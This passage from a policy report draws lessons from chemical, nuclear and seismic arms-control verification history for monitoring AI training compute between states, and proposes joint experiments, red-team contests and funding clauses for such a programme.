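| Verifiable data centre | Full attacks before it opens, scheduled ones afterwards | Budget includes spare monitors and servers | Monitor designs are public, and developers keep their models secret | Overall result always public |

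A supplier will reasonably worry that facts that are harmless on their own could reveal a secret when combined. For example, a power reading, a floor plan and a delivery date could together show when a company plans to train its next model. Researchers should therefore submit their full list of measurements at the start, so that the supplier can judge it as a whole.

### Britain's practice inspections

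In the late 1980s, the British government had to decide how much access to its secret sites it could accept. Governments were meeting in Geneva to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would let a member demand an inspection of any suspicious site in another member's territory. According to Hansard, the minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that these "challenge inspections" drew largely on a British proposal of 1986. If other countries agreed, their inspectors could ask to enter British military laboratories that had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

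The Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office therefore ran six practice inspections at government-owned facilities over two years. The defence minister Archie Hamilton explained in Hansard (1990) that the ministries wanted to know whether a sensitive site could prove it was obeying the convention while protecting its legitimate secrets. He said Britain was the first country to try this and that others had followed.

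The government also shared the work with the other negotiators while it was under way. Waldegrave took a paper about the trials to Geneva in June 1989 (Hansard, 1989). In July 1990 Britain submitted its analysis of the results, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990).

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises what John Walker of the Foreign Office learned from British trial inspections. Walker's main conclusion was that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided", although access could be limited and staff had to prepare the site carefully. He advised hosts to be as open as possible wherever they had no specific secret to protect, because this made inspectors more willing to believe them elsewhere. Staff who didn't know an answer should find it out instead of guessing.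 Records they already kept under domestic law could also help.

Hosts could be too helpful, though, and inspectors became suspicious when they felt led around. Walker told inspectors to follow paper trails, look for anomalies and not let their equipment take over the inspection. Britain was still holding such exercises in June 1999 (Hansard, 1999), so his advice probably reflects later trials as well as the first six.

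West Germany got a similar result from a trial at an air force ammunition depot in August 1989. Its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) concluded that experts could largely dispel a suspicion of chemical weapons by combining indirect signs with random checks, without the host disclosing anything sensitive.

*The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes how other treaties of the period protected secrets. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the host could impound unsuitable equipment when inspectors arrived, and only the host's staff could operate measuring devices. If the host covered an object, it had to show that the object was not a banned missile, for example by uncovering part of it or weighing it. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let hosts refuse to open any container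 with a dimension under two metres, which hindered inspectors little because they were looking for large weapons such as tanks.

A data centre could use the same idea for a locked room. If the cable into the room can carry only 10 kilowatts, the room can't run more than about ten H100s, and inspectors may not need to go in. They would still have to check for batteries and a second cable.

The British trials leave some doubt about how real inspections would go. Tucker notes that national trials had used teams of roughly ten people, whereas a large military or chemical site might need many more. No country had requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first five years, so nobody had tested the trials' lessons on a host with something to hide. Routine inspections, however, went well. Britain had received 28 by June 1999, 19 of them at current or former defence sites.

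A cheap first step for AI compute would be to hold practice inspections in Britain. British officials could play foreign inspectors at Isambard or a Growth Zone data centre and learn which secrets make inspection difficult. The owners would also learn what needs protecting, since a company that has never hosted an inspection will probably try to protect too much.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

Nuclear warheads are a harder case, because inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons must not learn how to make one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others acquire these weapons. In 2007 Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began to study how Norwegian inspectors could still confirm that Britain had dismantled a warhead. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described the project as the first such collaboration between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state.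 Four Norwegian laboratories worked with Britain's defence ministry and its Atomic Weapons Establishment, while VERTIC, a non-governmental verification organisation, observed.

Britain and Norway avoided real secrets by swapping roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear state giving up its last ten bombs, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania". The dummy bomb contained radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. In December 2008 the inspectors visited a mock weapons laboratory in Norway to learn their way around, and in June 2009 they returned to follow one bomb through several days of dismantling.

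The hosts searched and escorted the inspectors, covered sensitive objects and issued numbered notepads, which they collected and read afterwards. Torland's staff took all the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors could use their own computers only in a separate low-security building.

The inspectors sealed rooms and containers with tags marked with glitter in glue. The glitter forms a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so they could compare photographs to see whether anyone had replaced a seal. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

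Two teams, one in each country, had built an information barrier to the same design. The inspectors used it four times, and it confirmed the cobalt each time. They ended the exercise highly confident that the declared object had stayed in the declared process. But they could not confirm that the object had been a bomb to begin with, a difficulty specialists call the initialisation problem. They had also only simulated the check that the host's equipment was genuine.

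Both teams felt highly confident despite what the two governments called obvious weaknesses in the methods and the security. The teams had also become friendlier during the week. These are good reasons to be careful with participants' opinions in any similar trial of AI monitors, and to have a red team actually cheat.

A third exercise, in December 2010, went worse. Norwegian inspectors visited a real site at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, in an area not used for dismantling warheads. The organisers had told the British hosts to put security first and to wait for requests. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors received no building plans and misunderstood what the facility was for. The hosts couldn't discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether a seal or detector would work on them. Rules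 on explosives and fire restricted the visit more than the inspectors had expected, and they left without a suitable plan for a later inspection.

The two governments concluded that hosts and inspectors should agree on detailed procedures beforehand. They also recommended asking why each piece of information is classified, since a host could disclose some details of a building's security and then change them. A data-centre operator could do the same with an access code or a camera position, but not with the design of its next model.

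### How an information barrier works

The barrier has to let inspectors find out something about an object they are not allowed to see. The British and Norwegian design does this in five steps.

1. The two sides agree on the question and on what counts as a yes. The later version asked whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, was above a fixed threshold.
2. Staff place a detector beside the sealed container. It records the energies of the gamma rays coming out, which differ from one radioactive material to another.
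3. A closed electronic unit compares the readings with the agreed threshold.
4. The unit shows a green light for yes or a red light for no.
5. It deletes the readings immediately.

The host worries that the unit might secretly store or transmit the readings, which could reveal the warhead's composition. The inspectors worry that the host has altered the unit so that it always shows green. They can't settle this by looking at the readings, which the barrier is designed to hide, so each side has to inspect the device itself.

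The partners used ordinary commercial parts and a modular design to make inspection easier. The inspectors could ask the host to swap any module before use and then examine the removed one. After the measurement, they could still examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

A simplified example shows why swapping works. Suppose the host brings ten identical units, and the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host has altered one unit, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors choose that unit for the measurement and so don't take it apart. If the host has altered two or more, the inspectors will take apart at least one of them. This assumes that the inspectors can recognise an alteration, which is much easier with simple electronics.

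The engineers tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in autumn 2012. They then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. They wrote two versions of the software, one in a high-level programming language and one in instructions much closer to what the processor runs, to see which was easier to check. In 2015 the partners still called the barrier a research tool and expected practical difficulties in using it at an operational site. Hoibraten (2011) noted that a barrier is useful only to the extent that both sides trust it.

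### A yes-or-no monitor for AI workloads

A sealed box in a data centre could combine power and network readings, estimate how many operations a declared training run has used, and show only whether the total is below 10^26. The two states could design this box jointly, choose units at random and let the host operate it under supervision, much as Britain and Norway did. They could also use stand-ins for secrets, such as an openly available AI model in place of a confidential one, just as cobalt replaced plutonium.

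The initialisation problem also carries over. A green light doesn't rule out chips that aren't connected to the box, or a power recording that was false from the start. The box can only check what the host has declared. Norway and the United Kingdom found that their barrier couldn't test for a minimum mass of plutonium if the host wouldn't state any mass. Likewise, a box can only convert energy into operations if the host declares which chips are running and which number format they use.

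The biggest difference is that an operator can rewrite its software to make training look like inference, and can keep trying until something works. A host can shield plutonium or substitute something else, but the plutonium itself always emits the same gamma rays.

Another difficulty is that the barrier measured an object briefly and under observation, while a training run may last 100 days in a building the host controls. The glitter seals had trouble lasting through one exercise, and the partners warned that a host with a state's resources could exploit any weakness over a longer period.

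Many small answers can also reveal a lot when combined. A monitor that reports every five minutes gives 28,800 answers in 100 days, enough to show when runs start and stop. One report a day gives only 100, but the verifier may learn of cheating a day late. The threshold must also stay fixed, because a verifier who could choose a new one each time would need only ten yes-or-no answers to narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range.

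Deleting the readings immediately would be a mistake for AI workloads. If a warhead detector shows red, staff can usually measure the same object again, but inspectors can't go back and measure five minutes of past computing. The false-alarm rates reported so far suggest that they would have many alarms to investigate. The box could instead keep encrypted readings in storage that opens only when both sides agree, though this is riskier for the host because the stored data would be worth stealing.

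Finally, the box would be harder to inspect. The warhead barrier became more complicated as engineers added functions, even though it used only simple electronics. Re-running AI work needs modern processors with billions of components, which nobody can check by eye. Baker and colleagues call for small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure, but securing a computer doesn't show that its chips hadn't been compromised before they arrived. For now, a box that only adds up power readings would be much easier to trust, though it would make cheating easier.

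### Open research and secret attacks

Milton thinks early development should happen in public, while red-teaming needs the skills of a state's cyber agencies. This division is sensible because most early questions, such as how accurately a meter can detect training, require no secrets and benefit from many critics. For red-teaming, however, an intelligence agency may know ways to attack a chip that it will never explain to a university.

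The UK-Norway Initiative shows how much researchers can do in the open. The partners used no information that could help anyone build a weapon, so students from Russia, Egypt and four other countries could take part in later exercises, and the Norwegians could challenge assumptions that British specialists had held for years. The partners also published the information barrier's method in detail, and Reistad, Syed and colleagues examined it further in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (2019).

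Secrecy about one successful attack could spread to the open research behind the device and end that whole line of work. If an agency defeated a power meter by a classified method, officials might then classify the meter's design, the recordings used to develop it and the next paper by the university team that built it. Foreign researchers would have to leave, and a rival state could no longer inspect the device.

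These clauses continue the earlier ones and would limit that risk.

20. **Withdrawal.** A supplier may end agreed access early only for safety, a breach of contract or a written legal order. The Fund publishes the date and the type of reason.

21. **Listed secrets.** Before a test, the supplier lists the kinds of information it wants to protect and gives a reason for each. It may not add to the list because it dislikes a result.

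22. **Publish first.** The Fund publishes a device's design and software before a team with security clearance attacks it.

23. **No spreading backwards.** Classifying an attack does not classify the device, its test data or any earlier research. People who have not seen the classified finding may keep working and publishing under the usual review.

24. **Reply to the builders.** Within 30 days the cleared team tells the builders whether the device failed and, as far as it safely can, which part needs work.

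25. **No secret repairs.** A device fails if it works only with a component that the other side may not inspect.

Clause 24 will sometimes frustrate the builders. Naming the weak part may reveal how the agency attacks chips, so the builders may learn only that the device failed. The programme could employ one or two cleared engineers who see the full finding and suggest a repair that the builders can publish. Those engineers would have to accept more limits on their papers.

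Clause 25 will be unpopular with security agencies, which might prefer to fix a flaw quietly. But a rival state would refuse to install a monitor with a secret component, so if the builders can't repair the flaw openly, they should try another design.

No clause can fully prevent an agency from approving a flawed device so that it can exploit the flaw. The programme can make this less likely by giving the same device to a second team that doesn't work for the agency, and by letting outsiders attack the published design.

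## Research shared between rival states and through international bodies

Suppose a British team builds a power monitor for AI data centres, publishes the design and pays outsiders to attack it, and they all fail. A Chinese official could still have good reasons to refuse to install one. The attackers may have held back their best attack to use later. British engineers also chose which chips to calibrate the monitor with and how many false alarms to tolerate. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, rival states will probably never find a chip that both trust, although each may feel safe enough with its own.

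Working on the monitor together wouldn't remove these suspicions, and each side would still want to take the device apart. But both sides would have the same recordings to argue about, and they could agree on acceptable error rates before either had an accusation to defend. Their engineers would also know whom to call when a reading looked odd. American and Soviet officials lacked most of these advantages during the yield dispute.

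### The Group of Scientific Experts

In July 1973, seismologists from several countries met in Geneva to discuss how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings like this would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. Sweden submitted papers on the idea in March 1976, and on 22 July the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts.

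The Group had to design a worldwide system of seismic stations, communication links and data centres. It did not negotiate a ban or judge whether anyone had cheated. The United States attended the first session that August, and the Soviet Union had joined by the following summer.

The experts divided the data into two levels. Level I was a few numbers for each signal, such as arrival time and strength, which a station could send every day by telex. Level II was mainly the full recording, which other countries had to request. The main reason for the split was that telex lines were slow, but it also limited how much each state routinely handed over. A monitor for AI compute could work the same way, with a short daily report and detailed readings only when something looked wrong.

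Study groups did much of the detailed work, and their leaders often came from opposite sides of the Cold War. By 1986 a Canadian and an East German led the group on stations, and a Norwegian and a Bulgarian led the group on Level II data. Ralph Alewine, an American, led the group on data centres with a Swede. He helped design a system with Soviet scientists even though he argued that the Soviet Union was breaking the yield limit.

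The first large test ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984. Stations sent Level I data over the World Meteorological Organization's network, and experimental data centres used them to compile lists of seismic events. The Group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) called the test very successful and said most procedures had worked. However, the experts were still redrafting their full report 14 months after the last lists went out. Delegations also disagreed over whether the work should take account of progress towards a test ban, which some said was outside the Group's technical responsibilities.

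The second test was much larger, with 60 stations in 34 countries. It covered 42 days between 22 April and 9 June 1991, and this time the stations also sent full recordings. Each country ran a national data centre, some with help from others. International centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analysed the data and then compared results.

The Group acknowledged several problems in its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). About 20% of the 65,000 signal reports arrived late, and the centres could match fewer than half of them to an event. About half the stations were in or near Europe, while Africa and South America had few. All four centres had reported only about 40% of the events in the final lists. This would have been a problem under a treaty, because an event that worried the US government might not have appeared on Moscow's list.

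The experts had also not yet studied how to use the recordings to tell explosions from earthquakes, although they wrote in their report that this was crucial for states monitoring a ban. A similar group on AI compute could spend years collecting recordings of power use without agreeing on what counts as training. It should start with a small set of recordings, ask teams in two countries to classify them separately, and publish how often they disagree.

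The participating states mostly paid for their own stations and data centres, and the total cost is hard to establish. Some countries sent little data in 1991 because they were short of money, while others had help from an ally. The United States, for example, paid for NORSAR, a large group of seismometers in Norway whose staff played important roles in the Group, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). After the Cold War, researchers compared NORSAR's records with the American and Soviet lists of tests and found that it had detected every test listed.

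Console, a former member, also describes workshops in Tokyo, Erlangen, Ottawa and Linköping, and an American expert who invited everyone to a reception at his hotel once a session. Dahlman, who chaired the Group from 1983, later quoted the Royal Society's view that scientific cooperation can help build "much needed trust between states". Former members tend to remember the Group fondly, and friendships among seismologists didn't produce a treaty while the governments disagreed. But when serious negotiations began in the 1990s, negotiators had a tested design and people who could explain it. The Group's third test began in 1995 and became the prototype for the monitoring system of the 1996 test-ban treaty.

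### Private seismometers near the test sites

The Group worked slowly because governments had to agree at every step. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, bypassed its own government and signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. Thomas Cochran of NRDC and the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov led the project, according to Hughes's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran*.

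The scientists set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. On the same day the Soviet leadership approved *On building seismic stations* (1986). This decision instructed the foreign ministry to tell the Americans that the Soviet government supported the agreement, so only the American side of the project was private.

Private grants and donations covered the entire American share, $2.4 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*. The Los Angeles Times (1986) had earlier reported that the donors included foundations and more than 100 individuals. It also reported that the Soviet Union would share the total cost and that the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California was lending the first equipment.

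Although the project was privately funded, it still depended on the US government for visas. No Soviet scientists came when the Americans demonstrated equipment in the Nevada desert. The government had made their visas conditional on also visiting the nuclear test site and watching a demonstration of its preferred monitoring methods.

The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests when the project began, so the first recordings were mostly of earthquakes and background noise. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions in Kazakhstan to test the stations' sensitivity and measure how well high-frequency waves travelled through the local rock. They planned matching explosions in Nevada for 29 April 1988, using up to 15 tons of TNT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*.

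Seismologists could use the data from these experiments whatever they thought of a test ban. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* notes that the stations met the specifications for a planned global earthquake network. But the project also had a political purpose, which NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) described as demonstrating that verification was no obstacle to a moratorium or a ban. That purpose gave American officials an easy reason to distrust the results. Still, the project showed that the Soviet Union would let Americans operate instruments near its main test site, which many people had doubted.

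A foundation could start a similar project on AI compute for a few million pounds. It should state its question neutrally, for example by asking how small a training run two teams can detect.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The American and Soviet governments agreed in December 1987 to measure one of each other's nuclear tests, and signed detailed terms the following May. American scientists exploded the first device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Soviet scientists took measurements at the site. The roles were reversed for the second explosion, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both explosions were supposed to have yields between 100 and 150 kilotons. The governments paid for the work, but the cost is unclear.

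Both teams used the cable method that the Reagan administration favoured. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable from the bottom up. Instruments on the surface sent electrical pulses down the cable and timed their return, which showed how fast the cable was shortening. A faster shock wave meant a larger explosion. Distant stations also recorded the seismic waves, so scientists could compare two independent estimates of the explosion's size.

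The on-site measurements at Semipalatinsk came very close to Sykes and Ekstrom's seismic estimate. In June 1990 the governments signed new verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, allowing on-site measurements of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

Milton calls the experiment key to the development and adoption of nuclear verification technologies. That is reasonable for the cable method, but seismologists had worked out most of their calibration years earlier, and relations between the two governments had also improved. The experiment's main contribution was probably to give officials on both sides results they couldn't dismiss as the other side's propaganda.

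The experiment was an easy test, however, because it involved only two explosions, the hosts announced them in advance, and nobody tried to hide anything. A joint experiment on AI compute could also measure one known event in several ways. For example, one side could estimate the size of a declared training run with power meters while the other did so by re-running samples, and they could compare the results. They would then need a second experiment in which a participant deliberately cheats, to test whether these methods detect it.

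### Pooled money at the IAEA

Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fund its inspections through a regular budget, which leaves little money for inventing new equipment. Since the late 1970s, individual states have therefore paid for shared research through Member State Support Programmes, which develop and test safeguards equipment, analyse samples and train inspectors. The United States started the first programme. More than twenty states, including Russia and China, now have one, as does the European Commission.

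No reliable current total can be given here for the combined value of the programmes, partly because much of the support never passes through the agency's accounts. A state may pay its own laboratory to develop a seal, or send an engineer to Vienna at no cost to the agency.

The agency publishes its research needs and groups them into projects. When it wants a specific task done, it sends a request to one or more of the programmes. Each state decides whether to accept, pays for the work it accepts, and works with an agency staff member until the task is finished.

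Critics object that this lets donors set the priorities. If the agency asks for ten tasks and its members are willing to pay for only six, the donors decide which four to drop. They may prefer work that suits their own laboratories or equipment makers, and states without a programme have no say. The agency can decline an offer it doesn't need, but it is difficult to refuse free help from a major member.

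A pooled fund for AI verification could limit this by letting donors decide how only half their money is spent. If they gave €6 million on those terms, they would pick three of the ten tasks and the fund's director would pick three more, including any important one that no donor wanted to sponsor. But some donors would give less if they had less control. If the total fell to €4 million, the fund would support two fewer tasks, and the director would pick only two of the four. The rule is worth having if neglected tasks are important, which is likely for red-teaming, because few governments want to pay for proof that their own laboratory's device doesn't work.

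### A contest between national teams

IFP proposes a contest, with prizes for cheating on mock agreements and for catching cheats, that would fill the gap left by the Joint Verification Experiment. The organisers would first ask AI companies and governments what agreements they might want. Teams would then submit designs for verification systems, and judges would check them on paper for weaknesses and choose the best. Each winning team would get a cluster and a research budget. It could install any monitor on its own machines, and on another team's if both teams agreed.

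If the prizes reward teams for cheating successfully but not for keeping the rules, every team will cheat, and a monitor that always raises the alarm will look perfect. The organisers could prevent this by secretly drawing lots before each round to decide who may cheat, and paying honest teams a small amount for each round in which nobody wrongly accuses them. Teams should also be fined for false accusations. If the fine equals the prize for a correct accusation, a team gains on average only when it is more than 50% sure. The teams should agree on a higher standard for a real treaty, where a wrong accusation could end the agreement.

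The teams would also have to agree on how many trials they need. Suppose they want to claim that a monitor catches at least 95% of hidden training runs. A monitor that catches exactly 95% has a probability of 0.95^59, or about 0.049, of catching 59 in a row, so 59 catches without a miss support the claim with 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one, they need 93 trials in total. To show with the same confidence that it raises fewer than one false alarm a month, they need about three months of honest work with no alarm.

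These numbers hold only if the trials are a fair sample of what a cheat would do. Catching the same disguise 59 times shows very little about whether a different one would be caught, so each team should have to keep inventing new disguises.

A small version would fit into the illustrative £40 million programme. Two clusters of 64 H100s would cost about £3 million at the prices used earlier. The remaining £2 million of the joint-experiment budget would pay for five people for two years, and donors could supply the prizes, as IFP suggests. The organisers might not have to buy the clusters, because Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, a start-up, already runs a testbed for attacks on verification methods, with instruments fitted to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster.

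IFP's examples of possible teams include the American and British AI institutes. A contest between them would be the easiest to arrange, and they could probably find most of the technical flaws. But it wouldn't show whether Chinese engineers would accept the winning device. The organisers should therefore invite China from the first year, even if it declines, and publish the rules and recordings so that Chinese researchers can repeat the trials on their own chips.

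### Proposals for 2027 and the US-China dialogue

Milton wants Britain to bring together governments, AI developers and researchers to plan international verification experiments for 2027. He also wants verification to be a central topic at that year's AI summit in Geneva. The timetable is realistic for experiments on a few servers but would be very ambitious for any in a working data centre. No government is known to have committed to such an experiment.

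The dialogue between the United States and China that began in September 2026 is another possible channel. IFP recommends that the two governments use it to discuss which verification technologies they would use, and whether they would check each other directly or ask a third party to do it. Each would then continue developing its own equipment. This is less than joint research, but it could stop them from building incompatible systems. It is unclear whether any scientists have met under the dialogue to discuss verification.

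Other countries need to be involved as well. IFP points out that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of AI compute abroad, so an arrangement that covered only the United States and China would miss some of it. IFP suggests that the international network of AI institutes work on verification techniques with countries outside the network that have similar institutes, including China. The network could become something like the Group of Scientific Experts, provided its members gave it a narrow technical mandate and kept funding it when relations were bad.

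### Does better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, raises a serious objection to the idea that better monitors make agreements easier. He considers a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs to each other in advance. Each country fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other less certain of its compliance. Domestic opponents of the deal use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets.

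Advances in AI could speed up this cycle. A program that finds more cheating in compliance reports may also find more secrets in them. Regular reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers. States would also have to worry about what future systems might learn from data they hand over today.

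Daley cites the 1963 test ban negotiations, by which time Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that better seismology could not have determined either.

But the same history contains some evidence against him. Project Vela's data on Soviet earthquakes had probably helped to bring the American demand down from as many as twenty inspections. In that case, better monitoring led the verifier to ask for less access. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because seismic waves cross borders whether or not a state agrees and reveal little about how a bomb works, while records of computing are much more sensitive.

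Progress on one problem can worsen or ease another. Collecting more data usually increases the risk of leaks, while reducing false alarms lowers it. Suppose the verifier asked to see five minutes of a chip's work after each alarm. At the false-alarm rate in Kimpson's experiment, it would see nearly 1% of all the work at the site. A monitor with a hundredth as many false alarms would reduce this to less than 0.01%. Taking fewer readings could also help. In their power experiments, Gargiulo and Kulp could take far fewer with little loss of accuracy, and less frequent readings should generally reveal less about the model.

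The objection is strongest for stored data, because old readings reveal more as analysis improves. Encrypted storage that opens only with both sides' consent would help, though a state might refuse when its rival most wanted to see the data.

Daley wants monitors to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected state can check what a monitor collected, kept and passed on. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state. He also recommends joint testing before governments commit to treaty positions. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that this is possible, but thinks AI needs much shorter cycles than the Group's two decades.

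Joint experiments should therefore report how much secret information a monitor leaks as well as how much cheating it catches. The contest could include a third prize, for the team that learns most about a rival's secret work from the data the rival has agreed to share. If the winners learned a lot, the designers would have to change the monitor before any government installed it.

Joint research can't help with another of Daley's concerns, that a state which believes its lead in AI will soon become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring, however good the equipment is. In that case, the £5 million spent on joint experiments would have produced some useful engineering but no agreement.

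### What a rival could learn from working together

Security officials will worry that joint research gives a rival knowledge about chips, data centres or ways to attack them. The risk depends on how closely the two sides work together, so they could start with the stage of cooperation that reveals the least and stop at any point.

| Stage | What the two sides share | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
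| Exchange of recordings | Power readings from the same open AI model, run on each side's own chips | How efficient the chips are |
| Blind test | Verdicts on recordings prepared by referees | How good the other side's detection software is |
| Neutral laboratory | A jointly built monitor and engineers from both sides | How the other side inspects hardware |
| Home sites | Monitors on a working cluster in each country | Building layout, maintenance habits and some security measures |

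The first two stages need no visits and no transfer of chips. A rival could learn most of what they reveal about a commercial chip by buying one. This is less true of chips a country makes for its own use, so its government might prefer to begin with an older chip.

At a neutral laboratory, both sides could use ordinary commercial parts and an open AI model. In Cankaya's design, described in *If you can't trust then verify*, each side would send signals with a flashing LED and receive them with a light sensor, so neither would have to connect its equipment directly to the other's. For the last stage, the hosts should choose a cluster well away from military or intelligence work. Harack and colleagues also list this as a best practice.

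The nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem with the cable method, because a cable so close to a bomb could pick up electrical signals that revealed something about the weapon's design. The 1990 rules therefore provided for a device that stopped the visitors' instruments from recording those signals while still letting them measure the yield.

Knowledge of how to cheat is harder to protect. If British and Chinese engineers discover together that a disguise defeats every power meter, both governments have learned how to hide a training run. That is still better than only one of them knowing, and both would have an interest in fixing the flaw. But a government may send engineers who hold back their best attacks and learn everyone else's. The most dangerous methods should stay with national red teams, which would report only whether the monitor failed. Daley suggests giving such work to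 a panel that both sides trust. The panel would keep the methods secret and publish its conclusions with their margin of error. Finding people acceptable to both governments might take years.

If states refused all joint work, each would develop its monitor alone and discover its rival's objections only during negotiations, when changing the design would be slow and expensive.

These clauses continue the earlier ones.

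26. **Partners.** The Fund may run joint experiments with institutions in any country, including a rival, within the law on exports and sanctions.

27. **Costs.** Each government pays for its own team and equipment. The Fund may help a poorer country to take part.

28. **Error rates.** Before a test, the partners agree on acceptable rates of missed cheating and false alarms. They may not change these after seeing the results.

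29. **Same data.** All partners receive the recordings at the same time. The Fund publishes them unless they contain a secret listed before the test.

30. **Donors.** A donor to a joint fund may choose the use of no more than half its contribution.

31. **Visas and licences.** The government decides within 60 days whether to grant the visas and export licences that an experiment needs. The Fund publishes the number of refusals.

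Clause 31 wouldn't stop a government from cancelling an experiment during a diplomatic quarrel, as the United States in effect did when it withdrew its offer of a seismic station at Obninsk. The partners should therefore keep copies of the data and software in each country, so both teams can continue separately and compare results when relations improve.

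## Moving results into operational use and checking that the separation held

Once a monitor passes its joint experiments, an inspectorate, a body that checks whether states are keeping an agreement, would install it, maintain it and act on its readings. If researchers never talk to the inspectorate, they may build a device it can't use. But if the inspectorate controls the research, its managers will be reluctant to fund work proving that a cheat can defeat the equipment they already use.

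The inspectorate could gain influence as a method matures. During early research, it would only publish its needs. Before the red team starts, it would set the error rates it could accept. It would help run the field trial and then decide whether to adopt the monitor. It would not choose the researchers or approve their papers at any stage.

### From a laboratory result to a working monitor

The stages below are a proposal, and the numbers are illustrative.

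| Stage | Evidence required | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory proof | The method works on chips and disguises that its inventors did not use to develop it, and a second team gets the same result | The Fund, through grants |
| Prototype | Engineers from outside the original team build the device from the published design, and it runs for 90 days | The Fund, through contracts or the focused research organisation |
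| Hostile testing | After three months of attacks, no weakness remains that the builders can't repair openly, and the monitor catches 59 out of 59 new disguises | The red team's separate budget |
| Field trial | The monitor runs for six months in a working data centre and stays within agreed limits on false alarms and leaked secrets | The Fund and the future user, half each |
| Adoption | Outsiders audit the hardware, software and documents, and the user's own staff run the monitor for three months without help | The user, from its permanent budget |

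The power experiments on single H200 chips are still at the first stage, and Amodo's pilot is an attempt at the second. A method can also return to an earlier stage. If data centres replace their chips, a monitor that passed every test on the old ones needs at least a new laboratory proof.

Asking the future user to pay half the cost of the field trial shows whether it wants the monitor. But no inspectorate for AI compute exists, so a minister would have to name a stand-in, such as the Foreign Office. If no department wanted the monitor, the Fund could keep it ready for a later agreement by having three engineers retest it on each new generation of chips. This would cost £800,000 a year, including £200,000 for equipment, or 8% of the illustrative programme's annual budget.

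### How the third seismic test became a monitoring system

The Group of Scientific Experts carried out a handover of this kind in the 1990s. Its third test began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, according to NORSAR (1996), while governments were still negotiating the test-ban treaty. Stations around the world sent data to a single centre in Arlington, Virginia. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna report in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the centre had about 50 full-time staff and that the United States paid most of its estimated annual cost of $30 million.

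Part of the centre's software had started as a small research project. To locate an earthquake or explosion, analysts first have to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. In 1989 researchers at NORSAR developed a program to do this automatically. It laid a grid over the map and, for each point, added up the signals that would fit an event there. If the total passed a threshold, it reported an event. NORSAR used the method every day on stations in and around Norway, and ARPA later paid a contractor to extend it to the whole world.

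The Group also checked the centre's results. It sensibly had separate working groups for operating the system and evaluating it. The Group acknowledged in the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-quatrième session* (1996) that the centre's locations differed greatly from those of denser national networks. The centre drew an ellipse around each location that should have contained the true position 90% of the time. National centres reported that only just over half of their own locations fell inside these ellipses, so the system understated its location errors. The Group wanted to locate events of magnitude 4 and above to within 1,000 square kilometres, which is also the largest area the treaty allows for an on-site inspection.

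The Group proposed testing its corrections by publishing a second list of events alongside the normal one for a trial period. It also recommended an external audit of the centre's hardware and software, with an emphasis on documentation, to make sure that the future treaty organisation could operate and maintain them. This is a good requirement for AI monitors too, because an inspectorate needs to be able to repair its devices without relying on their inventors.

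The Group's most useful recommendation was to keep the test running until a new Preparatory Commission took over the work and its funding. The Commission, which states set up in November 1996 to prepare for the treaty, needed the extra time. At its first meeting it couldn't appoint a head or approve a budget. It settled both in March 1997, and its secretariat started work in Vienna with ten people.

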